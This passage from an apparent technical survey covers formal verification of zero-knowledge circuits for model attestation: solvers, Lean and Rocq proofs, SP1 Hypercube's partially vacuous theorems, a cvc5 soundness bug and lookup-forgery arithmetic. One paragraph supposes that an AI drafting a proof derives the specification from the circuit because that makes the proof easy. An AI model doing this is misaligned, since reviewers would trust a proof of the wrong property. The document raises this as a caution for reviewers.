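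In the repaired version, the circuit has a fifth bit for the sign and requires the difference to equal the value of the other four bits minus 16 times the sign bit. For a difference of 1, the sign bit has to be 0, because a sign bit of 1 would require the other four bits to equal 17, and their maximum is 15. Rewriting this part of the compiler so that a solver could check its rules did not reduce performance. On CirC's standard library, the rewritten version produced 559,445 constraints, the same number as the original with its bugs fixed, and ran slightly faster.

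A four-bit limit is low for model circuits, since it does not cover 8-bit weights or a 24-bit accumulator. It can also hide wrap-around. The product of four 4-bit factors fits in 16 bits, too small to wrap around in a 255-bit field, but the product of four 64-bit factors can reach 256 bits. The journal version that Ozdemir and colleagues published in 2025 still describes the verification as bounded. The split solver has since extended many of these checks to 32 bits, but division and remainder were still difficult.

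The frameworks ezkl and zkml don't use CirC, so these results don't apply to their circuits. Their developers could still use the same method by writing a contract for each operation that the framework translates, such as rescaling or ReLU, and verifying it at the bit widths that real models need.

### Intervals for a whole circuit

With contracts, someone has to decide on the ranges, but a program can also calculate them. Xue and colleagues use abstract interpretation, a technique that works out facts about all possible runs of a program without running it. For each variable in the circuit, their tool records an interval, any bits with known values and, where possible, a constant value. It starts with no restrictions on the variables and uses each constraint to narrow their possible values. It stops when no constraint can tighten any bound.

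Bounds can propagate in either direction. If z = x + y, with z between 0 and 10 and y between 0 and 3, then x must be between −3 and 10. A check in a later layer can therefore limit a value in an earlier one.

To handle wrap-around, the tool discards any bound that might not fit in the field's signed range. With p = 101, that range is −50 to 50. If x and y both lie between 0 and 7, their product is at most 49, and the tool keeps the bound. If y can be 8, the product can reach 56, which represents −45 in this field, so the tool treats the product as unknown. The tool may therefore miss some facts, but those it keeps are true of every witness the circuit accepts.

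The method can handle very large circuits. It took 2.9 hours on one with 38.4 million constraints, whereas the exact SMT run needed 11.4 hours for 116 constraints. Xue and colleagues use the intervals only to find redundant checks, but an auditor could also use them to check the connections between gadgets.

The auditor would have to check where each bound comes from. In the field with 101 elements, the sum 7 · 7 + 7 · 7 + 3 · 1 wraps around to 0. If a later gadget checks that the accumulator lies between 0 and 47, the tool derives that bound, which is correct for the field element 0 but not for the integer sum, 101. Only a bound calculated forward from the inputs and weights can show that a sum does not wrap, and there is no such bound if the circuit does not limit the weights.

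Intervals can also be too loose to be useful. After a softmax, the attention weights for 4,096 tokens might each lie between 0 and 8, with a total of at most 8. If the model multiplies them by numbers up to 127 and adds the products, the result cannot exceed 1,016. Interval arithmetic ignores the limit on the total and gives a bound of 4,161,536. The next gadget's assumption might then appear to fail even though the circuit is sound. The auditor can fix this by proving the limit on the total as part of the softmax contract and using it at the connection.

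### Avoiding circular reasoning

Redundant checks are common because frameworks build each gadget to work in isolation. In one zkml circuit, a ReLU table limits an output to between 0 and 128, and a later check requires the same value to lie between 0 and 256. The later check adds nothing, so the tool can delete it.

Deleting several checks is riskier than deleting one. In the circuit that requires x + y = 10, with x and y both between 0 and 10, either range check can be deleted but not both, because each is redundant only while the other remains.

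Xue and colleagues prevent this by recording how the tool derived each fact, in what they call a provenance graph. Before deleting a check, the tool looks for another derivation of everything the check enforces:

1. It considers the range check on x. The fact x ≤ 10 follows from the equation and y ≥ 0, and x ≥ 0 follows from the equation and y ≤ 10. The range check on y supplies both facts about y, so the tool deletes the check on x.
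2. It considers the range check on y. Without that check, y ≤ 10 would have to come from x ≥ 0. But the only remaining way to derive x ≥ 0 is from y ≤ 10.
3. The derivation has gone in a circle, so the tool rejects it and keeps the check on y.

If the tool had started with y, it would have deleted the check on y and kept the one on x. The order can affect how many checks the tool removes, but not whether the removals are safe.

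Contracts can be circular in the same way. If one gadget guarantees a range for x only when y is in range, and another guarantees a range for y only when x is in range, every connection looks valid although nothing limits either value. A network that runs strictly from one layer to the next avoids this as long as each layer's assumptions depend only on its inputs, its weights and earlier layers. An auditor who also uses bounds from later layers needs to record where those bounds came from, as the provenance graph does.

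The alternative is to delete one check at a time and repeat the whole analysis after each deletion. Xue and colleagues tried this on five small circuits with a four-hour limit for each, and only one finished, in 42 minutes. With the provenance graph, the same circuit took four seconds.

### Equal to the original

For each set of checks it deletes, the tool produces a certificate, and Rocq, a program that checks formal proofs, verifies it separately. A valid certificate establishes that the remaining constraints imply the deleted checks, so the reduced circuit accepts exactly the same witnesses as the original. If the tool has no verified rule for a type of constraint, it keeps the constraint. A separate cleanup step removes parts that no longer connect to the circuit's inputs or outputs, which Xue and colleagues treat as harmless.

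If someone has already verified the original circuit, the certificate lets the company use a smaller one without the auditor having to recheck the constraints that the tool removed. The smaller circuits cut proving time by a third on average.

The certificate is not evidence that the original circuit was correct. For example, if a model circuit's rescaling gadget, with p = 101, lacks the range check on its quotient, the circuit accepts 43 as well as 5 when it divides 45 by 8. The tool could delete thousands of redundant checks from the rest of the circuit and produce a valid certificate, and the reduced circuit would still accept 43.

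## Using proof assistants where solvers stop

Rocq, the program that checks the certificates for deleted constraints, is a proof assistant. An engineer writes definitions and theorems in its language and builds each proof from small steps, by hand or with helper programs called tactics. A small core program, the kernel, then checks every step of the finished proof. Much of the recent work on zero-knowledge circuits uses another proof assistant, Lean.

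A proof assistant's kernel checks each proof, so it doesn't matter how the proof was produced. Even if a tactic is long and full of bugs, the kernel rejects any proof that contains an invalid step. An SMT solver's "unsatisfiable" result usually gets no such independent check.

Proof assistants can also handle theorems about infinitely many circuits, such as those that hold for every length n and every odd prime p. A solver query has a fixed number of variables and a single prime.

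### A dot product of any length

A gadget that adds up n products of inputs and weights has the constraints s₀ = 0 and sₖ₊₁ = sₖ + xₖ · wₖ, and it outputs sₙ. Other gadgets keep every xₖ and wₖ between −B and B. Let Sₖ be the sum of the first k products over the ordinary integers. The theorem is that if n · B² is at most (p − 1)/2, then sₙ, read as a signed number, equals Sₙ.

The proof uses induction, which establishes the result for length 0 and then shows that each length follows from the one before:

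1. For length 0, both sums are 0.
2. Suppose the theorem holds for length k, and that (k + 1) · B² is at most (p − 1)/2. Then k · B² is also within the limit, so sₖ equals Sₖ.
3. By the next constraint, sₖ₊₁ equals Sₖ + xₖ · wₖ modulo p, which is Sₖ₊₁ modulo p.
4. No product is larger than B² in absolute value, so Sₖ₊₁ lies between −(p − 1)/2 and (p − 1)/2.
5. Two different integers in that interval are never equal modulo p. So sₖ₊₁, read as a signed number, is exactly Sₖ₊₁, and the theorem holds for length k + 1.

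With p = 101 and values from −3 to 3, the theorem covers up to five products, whose sum is at most 45. Six products can reach 54, which the circuit would treat as −47. With Sable's prime and 8-bit values, the theorem covers up to 66,052 products, slightly more than the 65,011 that Sable's rounding gadget always accepts.

A solver query for the longest 8-bit sum in Sable's models would need 27,648 products of unknown inputs and weights, and its result wouldn't cover a longer sum. With the theorem, the engineer supplies n, B and p, and Lean checks only one inequality. The same theorem applies to every layer that uses the gadget.

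A second induction, over the network's layers, can cover depth. If each layer turns correct, in-range inputs into correct, in-range outputs, then a network with any number of such layers is correct. The contracts between gadgets become part of the theorem, and the kernel checks that they fit together.

The disadvantage of a proof assistant is that someone has to find the argument, while a solver needs no hint about induction or the bound n · B². A solver is also better at finding mistakes because it can return a bad witness. A failed proof attempt may leave the engineer unsure whether the theorem is false or just hard to prove. It makes sense to run a solver on lengths 1 to 5 before trying to prove the theorem for all n.

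### Getting the circuit into the proof assistant

A theorem in Lean is about a circuit defined in Lean, but the prover runs a circuit that other software builds, often in Rust. Kolozyan and colleagues distinguish four ways to connect the two:

| Method | How it works | Example | What it leaves on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | A tool records the constraints as the circuit code produces them | CertiPlonk | The extraction tool |
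| Translation | A compiler converts the circuit or its source code through an intermediate language | Picus in RISC Zero's build process | The compiler |
| Hand-writing | A person or an AI system rewrites the circuit in the proof assistant | CertiK's model of zkWasm in Rocq | The match between the copy and the original |
| Correctness by construction | The engineer writes the circuit in the proof assistant and proves it there | Clean | Any later processing of the circuit |

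Nethermind's *Formally Verifying Zero-Knowledge Circuits* introduces CertiPlonk, which works with Plonky3, a Rust toolkit for proof systems. Plonky3 code normally passes its constraints to a component called a builder. CertiPlonk replaces this builder with one that uses symbols instead of numbers and writes the constraints out in Lean. Replacing the builder this way means developers don't have to change their circuits.

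Nethermind's worked example adds two 8-bit numbers. The circuit requires a + b = 256r + c, where r must be 0 or 1 and c must fit in 8 bits. For a = 200 and b = 100, the only solution is r = 1 and c = 44. Without the limit on c, the circuit would also accept r = 0 and c = 300. Nethermind proved in Lean that c is always the sum modulo 256, that equal inputs give equal outputs, and that every valid pair of inputs has a witness.

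CertiPlonk also uses a solver in a safer way. Its tactic sends a statement about field arithmetic to cvc5, which searches for a Gröbner-basis argument. The tactic then rebuilds that argument in Lean, so an error in cvc5's argument makes the rebuilt proof fail instead of producing a false theorem.

Extraction stays close to the real circuit but discards the structure of the code. A loop that adds 27,648 products becomes 27,648 separate operations, and someone has to recognise the pattern before applying the theorem about length n. This makes proofs longer and harder to reuse. In Clean, the engineer can define the circuit as a function of n, which makes induction easier to use. Clean also covers the software that computes the witness, so a proof can show that honest runs succeed. SP1, a zkVM, now combines the two methods by extracting its constraints and expressing them in Clean.

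The most promising target in a model circuit is probably the framework's gadget library, because a proof that covers a gadget at every size would apply to every model that uses it. This would require new work, because CertiPlonk reads Plonky3 circuits, while ezkl and zkml build on Halo2. Nethermind has a separate verification effort for Halo2.

### Turning field arithmetic back into bits

Many gadgets imitate ordinary computer arithmetic inside a prime field. Proving one correct requires relating field elements to bit-vectors, and SMT solvers are slow at converting between them. *Automating Bitvector and Finite Field Equivalence Proofs in Lean* (Pertseva, Robert and colleagues, 2026) presents a tactic, BitModEq, that translates the whole problem into bit-vectors.

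Their main example is a formula from the zkVM Jolt for the bitwise "or" of two numbers. For each pair of bits, it computes x + y − xy, which is 0 if both bits are 0 and 1 otherwise. BitModEq would prove this in four steps:

1. It rewrites the field elements as natural numbers. The subtraction might wrap around, so the tactic first tries to show that xy is never larger than x + y.
2. Separate intervals for the two sides aren't enough, because xy can be 1 and x + y can be 0, though never at the same time. The tactic therefore tries all four combinations of x and y, and the inequality holds in each.
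3. With wrap-around ruled out, it drops the "modulo p" and converts the natural numbers to short bit-vectors. If step 2 had failed, the bit-vectors would have needed room for p itself.
4. Another tactic turns the bit-vector statement into a Boolean formula and proves it.

BitModEq verified this formula for numbers of up to 32 bits in under five minutes. With five minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory, cvc5 verified it for up to 3 bits, or 9 when the query assumed that the conversion never overflowed.

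The full comparison covered two versions of Jolt's lookup tables, with 20 minutes per problem, and the CirC compiler's translation rules, with five minutes:

| Problems | Total | BitModEq | cvc5, default solver | cvc5, split solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jolt, 8-bit tables | 24 | 24 | 21 | 10 |
| Jolt, 32-bit tables | 15 | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| CirC, 0 to 6 bits | 280 | 185 | 243 | 222 |
| CirC, 8 to 32 bits | 1,038 | 552 | 378 | 300 |

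The Jolt figures for cvc5 come from the easier queries, which assume no overflow. On the full queries, cvc5's default solver proved only 4 of the 24 problems and none of the 15, partly because many of the queries took too long even to write out. BitModEq always worked with the full, stronger statement.

On the CirC rules, cvc5 did better than BitModEq at widths up to 6 bits, but BitModEq did better at every larger width tested. BitModEq is weak where a rule depends on properties of the field itself, such as reciprocals, and Pertseva and colleagues estimate that 42% of the CirC problems involve such properties. Producing a proof that the kernel could check took little extra time. On the Jolt problems that BitModEq solved, kernel checking took 4% of the running time, while working out ranges took 52%.

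The comparison also exposed a bug in CirC, which its developers have since fixed. The bug affected arithmetic right shifts, which divide a signed number by a power of two and round down, as a rescaling gadget may have to. It appeared at 32 bits but not at smaller widths, so the earlier four-bit checks could not have found it. The solver cvc5 found the bug, which is another reason to use a solver alongside a proof assistant.

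None of these problems came from a neural-network circuit, but range checks, shifts and sign handling in model circuits have the same structure, so BitModEq may work well on them. The inductive proof is better suited to long weighted sums, because translating thousands of products of unknown numbers into bits would create an enormous formula.

### What FlashProve's Lean proofs cover

FlashProve, Anthropic's system for proving a language model's output, is the most prominent use of a proof assistant in this field. Its developers used Lean to prove three properties of the protocol, namely completeness, soundness and zero knowledge. According to Pogorelec, the parts of the system have different kinds of support:

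| Part | Evidence | What an error could do |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Lean proofs of the three properties | Undermine the design itself |
| Verifier written in Lean | A Lean proof that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem | Accept a forged proof |
| Fast verifier written in C++ | Agreement with the Lean verifier on every test proof | Accept a forgery that the Lean verifier rejects |
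| Prover | Ordinary testing and auditing | Fail on an honest run or leak information about the weights |
| Match between paper, Lean protocol and running code | Comparison by hand | Make the theorems describe a different system |

A bug in the unverified prover can't make a sound verifier accept a false statement. But a bug in generating random numbers, for example, could reveal something about the weights, because the zero-knowledge theorem applies only to a prover that follows the protocol. A company that wants to keep its weights private therefore has more reason than its customers to audit the prover.

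For customers, the main gap is the C++ verifier. Test proofs can show that it agrees with the Lean verifier on ordinary cases, but an attacker would look for an unusual case where the two disagree. A customer can avoid this risk by running the slower Lean verifier on any important proof, such as one behind a published safety result.

It is less clear how much the theorems establish about the model circuit. Pogorelec and Solberg both describe theorems about the protocol, and Solberg contrasts the proved protocol with tested C++ and CUDA programs. Neither mentions a theorem that the equations for each layer compute the intended integer model function. Proving the protocol sound would not show this, because a protocol can be sound for equations that leave out a range check.

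A reviewer can settle this by reading the soundness theorem's conclusion about an accepted proof. If the conclusion is only that the prover knows a solution to a list of polynomial equations, the theorem covers the protocol, and somebody still has to verify the equations. If the conclusion is that the reply equals F(W, x), with F defined in ordinary integer arithmetic, the theorem also covers the circuit, and the reviewer would then have to compare the definition of F with the architecture of Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic's team provides an interactive visualizer for reading the Lean statements, but doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the code all match.

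Sable has almost the opposite strengths. Solberg's two theorems cover its gadgets, but only with pen-and-paper proofs, and a machine-checked proof of the protocol is still future work. An ideal system would have machine-checked proofs of both the gadgets and the protocol.

Song has done part of this in FlashProve-Next, a project independent of Anthropic. Its 28 Lean files include proofs about the protocol, executable verifiers and six kinds of gadget. For the gadgets, Song proved that the constraints imply the intended relations between integers. The files contain 696 declarations, though that number doesn't measure coverage, and no uses of "sorry", Lean's keyword for skipping a proof. Song also labels each technical claim as proved in Lean, proved on paper, assumed, measured, estimated or still open. For example, the zero-knowledge argument is still open for the faster design used in the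 450-second proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The system also assumes that the provider's floating-point software stays within stated rounding limits, an assumption Song supports with measurements.

### Running the model on a virtual machine

An engineer can avoid building a circuit for the model by writing the integer model function as an ordinary program, compiling it for an instruction set such as RISC-V, and proving its execution with a zkVM. All models then share one fixed circuit, so a proof that this circuit is sound would benefit every attestation that used it.

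The circuit would also have a ready-made specification, since RISC-V has a formal description in the Sail language that several verification projects use as their reference. By contrast, each integer model function needs its own specification.

Wrap-around is less dangerous on such a machine. A sum of 8-bit products can overflow a signed 32-bit register once it has more than 133,144 terms, but the processor's rules specify the result. If the circuit enforces those rules, a dishonest prover can't choose between two outputs. The overflow would be a programming error that gives everyone the same wrong number, and ordinary tests can find it.

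The engineer still has to show that the program computes the right function and that the compiler preserved that function. Proving the compiled instructions correct would cover both, so no one would have to trust the compiler.

However, no zkVM has been verified from end to end, and Kolozyan and colleagues found large differences between the parts:

| Part of the zkVM | What people have verified | What is missing |
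|---|---|---|
| Constraints for instructions | Soundness for many machines, including SP1 and OpenVM | Completeness in most cases |
| Lookups and memory checks that connect instructions | Almost nothing | OpenVM's proofs assume that these connections are sound |
| Precompiles (special circuits for costly operations) | A few, including a circuit for the hash function Keccak | Most others |
| Software that computes the witness | Research prototypes | Proofs for production systems |
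| Proof system | Work on its mathematical building blocks | A link to production code |
| Verifier | One contract, for ZKsync Era, matches its specification | A proof that the specification is sound |

The connections are especially important for a neural network, because the program constantly reads weights from memory. Even if every multiplication instruction is correct, a prover who could make a memory read return a different weight could run a different model. The version verified also matters, because some zkVMs have several releases a year and several of the published proofs cover outdated code.

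Proving time is a bigger obstacle for large models. A simple program needs at least four instructions per parameter, to load the weight, load the input, multiply them and add the product to the sum. Llama 4 Maverick uses 17 billion parameters per token, which requires 68 billion instructions. At 100 million proved instructions per second, proving one token would take more than 11 minutes. To match FlashProve's 110 tokens per second, the zkVM would have to prove about 7.5 trillion instructions per second. The calculation ignores shortcuts such as instructions that process several numbers at once, but those would fall far short of making up the difference.

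For small models, a zkVM could be the easier choice. A bank's credit model with 10,000 weights, for example, would need about 40,000 instructions for its multiplications. For larger models, developers could add a precompile for matrix multiplication. This would remove most of the overhead but bring back a specialised circuit, which might have missing constraints. Nethermind found a critical bug when it tried to verify another specialised circuit, a Keccak implementation by the company Scroll. A matrix precompile could still be worthwhile, because engineers would only need to verify that circuit and its connection to the processor, and every model could then use it.

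### What changes when AI writes the proofs

Formal proofs used to take experts years, which is the main reason most software doesn't have them. That is changing quickly. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. The zkVM route needs proofs about compiled code, although proving a security property establishes less about a program than proving that it computes a particular model function.

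AI can also formalise the cryptography. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes using Claude to check VEIL, a method for adding zero knowledge to certain proof systems. VEIL rests on thirty pages of new arguments that had not yet been peer reviewed. Claude formalised the main theorems in Lean. Dalal considers this strong evidence that the theorems follow from their stated assumptions, but not a substitute for a thorough review.

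Because the kernel checks each proof, a reviewer doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote it and can focus on the definitions and theorem statements. For the dot-product theorem, the reviewer can skip the five steps of the proof and check that the constraints match the real circuit, that the circuit enforces the bounds on x and w, and that the integer sum is what the model is supposed to compute.

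An AI system can also draft the specification, but the kernel doesn't check whether the specification is the right one. Suppose a circuit rounds down where the integer model function rounds to the nearest integer. An AI system might derive the specification from the circuit because that makes the proof easy. The specification could then require rounding down, and Lean would accept a proof that the circuit always meets it.

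Someone should therefore write or review the specification independently and test it. Lean definitions can often run as programs, so an engineer can give the same inputs to the Lean version of the model function and to the software that produced the benchmark score, then compare the outputs. For small components, the engineer can test every possible input. The team that modelled Jolt's lookup tables in the proof assistant ACL2 compared every entry with the Rust code for tables of up to 65,536 entries, and used random tests for larger ones. An activation table with 16,384 rows is well within that range.

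When proofs take less effort, it also becomes more realistic to repeat the work whenever the circuit changes. Kolozyan and colleagues warn that a guarantee becomes less reliable if nobody rechecks it after each code change, and they consider AI-generated proofs a poor fit for automatic build systems so far. Rerunning the kernel on an old proof is easy, but a change to a gadget can break the proof, and a person or an AI system then has to repair it before the next release. The repair must not change the theorem statement unless a person has agreed that the intended computation has changed.

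## What a passed check still leaves on trust

Most circuit checks so far rely on a solver's result that no proof-checking kernel has verified. If the solver is wrong, an engineer can query every gadget in a model circuit, get "unsatisfiable" each time, and still approve a faulty circuit.

### How cvc5 rejected an equation with solutions

TBTL was testing its checker NAVe when cvc5's split solver returned "unsatisfiable" for a formula that had solutions. The team cut the formula down to a single equation, 2a + b = 4, over a 254-bit field. One solution is a = 0 and b = 4, and another is a = 2 and b = 0. The solver ruled out both in four steps:

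1. It matched b + 2a with the pattern b₀ + 2b₁, which circuits use to build a number from two bits.
2. It worked out that this sum equals the constant 4.
3. It compared 4 with 2². Two bits add up to at most 3 in this pattern, so a total of 4 or more is impossible.
4. It reported a contradiction, which made the whole query unsatisfiable.

Step 3 is valid only if a and b are bits, and nothing in the query required that. The program tested whether the variables were bits only a few lines later, before a different step. To fix the bug, TBTL moved six lines of code so that the test came first. Alex Ozdemir, one of the split solver's designers, confirmed the bug and approved the fix, which became part of cvc5 on February 27, 2026.

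This mistake was particularly bad for circuits because the solver assumed constraints that a faulty circuit may lack. Suppose a designer writes the three-bit range check r = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ but forgets to require that b₀, b₁ and b₂ are bits. An engineer sets r = 10 and asks the solver whether the circuit can accept it. The circuit can, with b₀ = 10 and b₁ = b₂ = 0. But the faulty rule would have assumed that all three variables were bits, and three bits can't express 10, so the solver would have returned "unsatisfiable" and the range check would have looked sound.

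The rule applied only to sums that equal a known constant. Many determinism queries leave the sum as a variable, so they wouldn't have triggered the bug directly. But a constant can appear during the search, when the solver tries one value from a list of alternatives, and the bug could then have eliminated a branch that contained a forgery.

TBTL names four tools that rely on cvc5: Picus, CirC, NAVe and CertiPlonk. Of these, NAVe and at least the open-source version of Picus use the split solver. TBTL doesn't name any circuit that either tool wrongly approved, but anyone who relies on an older result from either tool should rerun the queries with a corrected version of cvc5.

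### Catching a solver's mistakes

A certificate would have exposed this error. To certify that 2a + b = 4 has no solution, the solver would have to write 1 as a multiple of 2a + b − 4. This is impossible, because every such multiple is 0 when a = 0 and b = 4. A certificate that used the rule about bits would have to include the constraints that make a and b bits, and the query contained none. But prime-field solvers don't yet produce complete certificates.

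The engineer can run a second solver today, and any correct one would find a = 0 and b = 4 almost immediately. On hard queries, the second solver may not finish. In the determinism tests on CirC's rules, cvc5's first solver returned no verdict on at least 391 of the 582 queries that the split solver decided. Both solvers also use the same algebra library, CoCoA, so a bug there could make both wrong. If the engineer has written the wrong query, two correct solvers will return the same useless answer.

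Kernel-checked proofs are the strongest remedy. CertiPlonk's tactic rebuilds cvc5's argument in Lean, which would have rejected any proof that 2a + b = 4 is unsolvable, because the equation has solutions. Producing these proofs takes more work than running a solver, and the available tactics don't yet handle every gadget.

An engineer can also test the solver on a gadget that is broken on purpose. In the example, the engineer would delete the three bit constraints and ask again whether the circuit accepts r = 10. If the solver still returns "unsatisfiable", there is a mistake in the solver or in the query. The test takes one extra query per constraint and works with any solver, but it can't show that the solver is right about other queries.

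### The rest of the trusted computing base

The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for a verification result to be reliable. Kolozyan and colleagues divide it into two parts. One concerns the target, including the components modelled, the specification used and how closely the model matches the running code. The other concerns the tools, including the kernel, any axioms, the solvers and the theorem statements.

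The translation between tools must also be trusted. Kolozyan and colleagues point out that even if a solver produces a certificate that a kernel can check, someone may still have to trust the encoding of the question. The certificate can be valid even if the formula misstates that question. In their survey of 48 practitioners, more than 80% of both developers and auditors were at least somewhat concerned about the trusted computing base when using formal verification tools.

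### The 62 instructions of SP1 Hypercube

A recent case shows how much a theorem's wording matters. Succinct's *Formal Verification of SP1 Hypercube* announced in October 2025 that Succinct and Nethermind had verified the core of this zkVM in Lean against the official RISC-V specification. The announcement covered 62 processor instructions. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, compared it with the published proofs and found the following:

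| State of the proof | Instructions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | 40 arithmetic and logic instructions, 7 jumps and branches, 4 stores | 51 |
| True only because its assumptions contradict each other | SLTI, which compares a number with a constant | 1 |
| Assumes away valid inputs | JALR, a jump to a computed address | 1 |
| No theorem | LUI, AUIPC and LD | 3 |
| Right specification, unfinished proof | LB and LBU, which load one byte | 2 |
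| Wrong specification, unfinished proof | LH, LHU, LW and LWU, which load two or four bytes | 4 |

Because of a copying error, the SLTI theorem assumed that a certain column of the circuit's table holds 0 and also that it holds 1. No run can meet both assumptions, so the theorem establishes nothing about any run, but Lean still accepted it. Similarly, a theorem about the rescaling gadget that begins "if q is at most 11 and at least 20" is true whatever follows. The remedy is to exhibit one example that meets all of a theorem's assumptions, which would have been impossible for SLTI. The circuit itself was correct, and the repaired theorem was easy to prove.

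The theorems for loading two or four bytes compared the circuit with the specification for loading one byte. These proofs were also unfinished, but finishing them would have established the wrong property.

For a neural network running on such a machine, the load instructions matter most, because they fetch every weight and input. Multiplication and addition had complete proofs, but no load instruction did. The proofs also assumed that memory is consistent, meaning that a read returns the value last written to that address. They are therefore good evidence that the machine multiplies correctly, but much weaker evidence that it uses the right weights.

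SP1's circuit had a real bug in its handling of JALR, a RISC-V jump instruction. RISC-V computes the target address by adding two numbers and setting the last bit of the sum to zero, so a sum of 1,001 means a jump to address 1,000. SP1 left out the second step and required the sum itself to be a multiple of 4, so it rejected this valid jump. The theorem also assumed that the sum was a multiple of 4, which excluded the inputs on which the circuit failed. RISC-V's standard test suite exposed the error.

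This was a completeness bug. An honest prover would crash, but a dishonest one gained nothing. Succinct fixed it in version 6.1.0.

Some assumptions apply to every instruction, including one of the four axioms, which states that SP1's optional memory protection is off. With the protection on, the constraints that Gunton describes no longer force each instruction to match the loaded program. A verifier who relies on the theorems has to make sure it is off.

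Alex Hicks found the vacuous theorem and the wrong load widths by having an AI agent list every theorem with its assumptions and compare each one with the RISC-V specification.

A reader who took "62 verified instructions" at face value would have been wrong about 11 of them. Gunton found no way to forge a proof, however, and 51 sound theorems are a substantial achievement. Succinct also listed several of the main assumptions in its announcement.

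### The same failures in other verified code

Problems like SP1's have occurred elsewhere. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries with formally verified parts. Nine were in code that the proofs didn't cover, and one of these caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, and included a wrong constant, a missing step and a false proof about how the code converts data to bytes.

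Kobeissi found the same kinds of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library. The projects differed in how clearly they documented what the proofs covered and in whether they reran the proofs automatically after each change. Neither project is a zero-knowledge circuit, so the proportions don't apply to model attestations, but it would be sensible to check an attestation for both unverified code and wrong specifications.

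*Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) concerns Hax, a tool from the company Cryspen that translates Rust programs for use in proof assistants. Kobeissi describes the problem as verification that "covers less than it appears to cover". In a summary, *The Verification Facade* (2026), Kobeissi's company Symbolic Software distinguishes these toolchain gaps from its earlier findings about the libraries. Bhargavan (2026), writing for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, argues for stating guarantees precisely and says that the company has begun revising its documentation to do so.

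Translation from Rust matters for model attestations because many provers and verifiers are written in Rust. Kolozyan and colleagues explain that Rust has no complete formal definition to check a translator against, so the translator's output has to be trusted. These translators also accept only part of the language, and they treat some of the fastest code, such as instructions that process several numbers at once, as a black box.

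### From the checked circuit to the verification key

Even a correct proof of a correct theorem may be about an old version of the circuit. SP1's published proofs recorded which versions of Lean and its mathematics library they needed, but not which version of SP1 the constraints came from. Gunton recommends recording every version and repeating the extraction and the proofs whenever the relevant code changes.

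A solver's verdict applies only to the gadget it checked, and a small change can make a safe gadget unsafe. With p = 101, the rescaling gadget that divides by 8 is safe with 12 permitted quotients, since 8 · 12 = 96, which is less than 101. If the company doubles the scale to improve accuracy, the gadget divides by 16. With the same quotient limit, the product is now 192, which exceeds 101, so the arithmetic can wrap around. For v = 0, the circuit then accepts q = 6 and r = 5 as well as q = 0 and r = 0, because 16 · 6 + 5 = 101.

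Somebody also has to establish that the verification key came from the circuit that the engineer checked:

1. Obtain the framework and the model's architecture in the recorded versions.
2. Compile the circuit and compare its digest with that of the circuit in the solver queries.
3. Run the setup on that circuit and compare the resulting key with the one that customers use.

Some proof systems mix secret random numbers into the keys, and anyone who knows those numbers can forge proofs. In such a system, repeating the setup gives a different key, so the third step requires a public record of the original setup instead.

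An outsider can follow these steps without knowing the weights if the weights are part of the witness. If they are constants in the circuit, as in the bank attestations, only someone with the weights can reproduce the key. Everyone else has to trust the company or an auditor.

### When 101 false lookups disappear

An SMT query presupposes that the proof system really does force each looked-up value to be in the table. Sable's lookup method, LogUp, enforces this with fractions. The prover states how often each table entry v occurs among the looked-up values a₁ to a_N, and calls this count m(v). The verifier then checks the following equation at a random point X, with the sum on the right running over the whole table:

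1/(X − a₁) + … + 1/(X − a_N) = Σ m(v)/(X − v)

Suppose p = 101, the table holds the numbers 0 to 7, and the three lookups are 2, 2 and 5. At X = 10, the left side is 1/8 + 1/8 + 1/5. Modulo 101, 1/8 is 38 and 1/5 is 81, so the sum is 157, which reduces to 56. The right side is 2/8 + 1/5, which is also 56.

Suppose the prover adds a lookup of 43, which is not in the table. It contributes 1/(10 − 43), which is 52 modulo 101, so the left side becomes 108, or 7, and no longer matches the right side. The prover can't repair this by changing the counts, because the protocol fixes them before it draws X.

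But if the prover looks up 43 exactly 101 times, the contribution is 101 · 52, which is 0 modulo 101. The left side is 56 again, and the check passes. Testing more random points would not help, since 101 copies of 1/(X − 43) sum to zero modulo 101 at every X where the fractions are defined.

In Sable's longest proofs, p copies of one false entry would make up only 0.3% of the lookups. Solberg prevents the attack by using batches that each hold fewer than p lookups and have their own counts. The prover has to assign lookups to batches before the protocol draws X. A larger field, such as FlashProve's 64-bit field, also removes the problem because it has far more elements than the number of lookups any current model needs.

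A query about a single gadget can't reveal this fault, because each gadget is correct if its lookups work. The limit applies to the whole proof, so a reviewer has to count all the lookups in it.

### How strong the proof system is

Proof-system soundness is probabilistic. For Sable, Solberg calculates that a prover who computes Q hashes can prove a false statement with probability at most about Q · 2⁻¹⁰³·⁴. Even after 2⁸⁰ hashes, the chance would be at most about one in 11 million.

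That figure rests on a pen-and-paper analysis. Sable combines several known techniques to open many committed columns of different lengths together. Solberg knows of no published theorem that covers this exact combination, so the analysis joins existing theorems for that step. The affected term is about 2⁻¹⁶⁰, which leaves a wide enough safety margin that a small slip in the step would probably not matter, though a flaw in the reasoning could.

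Machine-checked protocol proofs reduce this risk, but they can also be flawed. Oechsner, Pereira and Scholl (2025) examined an implementation of a zero-knowledge protocol that came with machine-checked proofs. They found that its soundness proof was flawed and that an attacker could convince an honest verifier of false statements. As with SP1, reviewers have to read the definitions as well as run the checker.

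### Challenges that come from a hash

In many proof systems, the verifier would ideally send the prover random challenges, such as the point X in LogUp, but every customer would then have to take part in a live exchange. The Fiat–Shamir transformation avoids this by computing each challenge as a hash of everything the prover has sent so far. One of Sable's 4,096-token proofs uses about 510,000 such challenges. The security analysis treats the hash function as if it returned truly random values, an idealisation called the random-oracle model.

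A common mistake is to leave the public statement out of the hash that produces the challenge. In a toy protocol for attesting a score s, the prover sends A and B, and the verifier checks that A + e · s = B modulo 101. The challenge e should be a hash of A, B and s. If the programmer omits s, a prover can choose A = 10 and B = 60 and compute the hash before choosing s. If e is 5, the prover solves for s, gets 10, and passes the check even though no model achieved that score.

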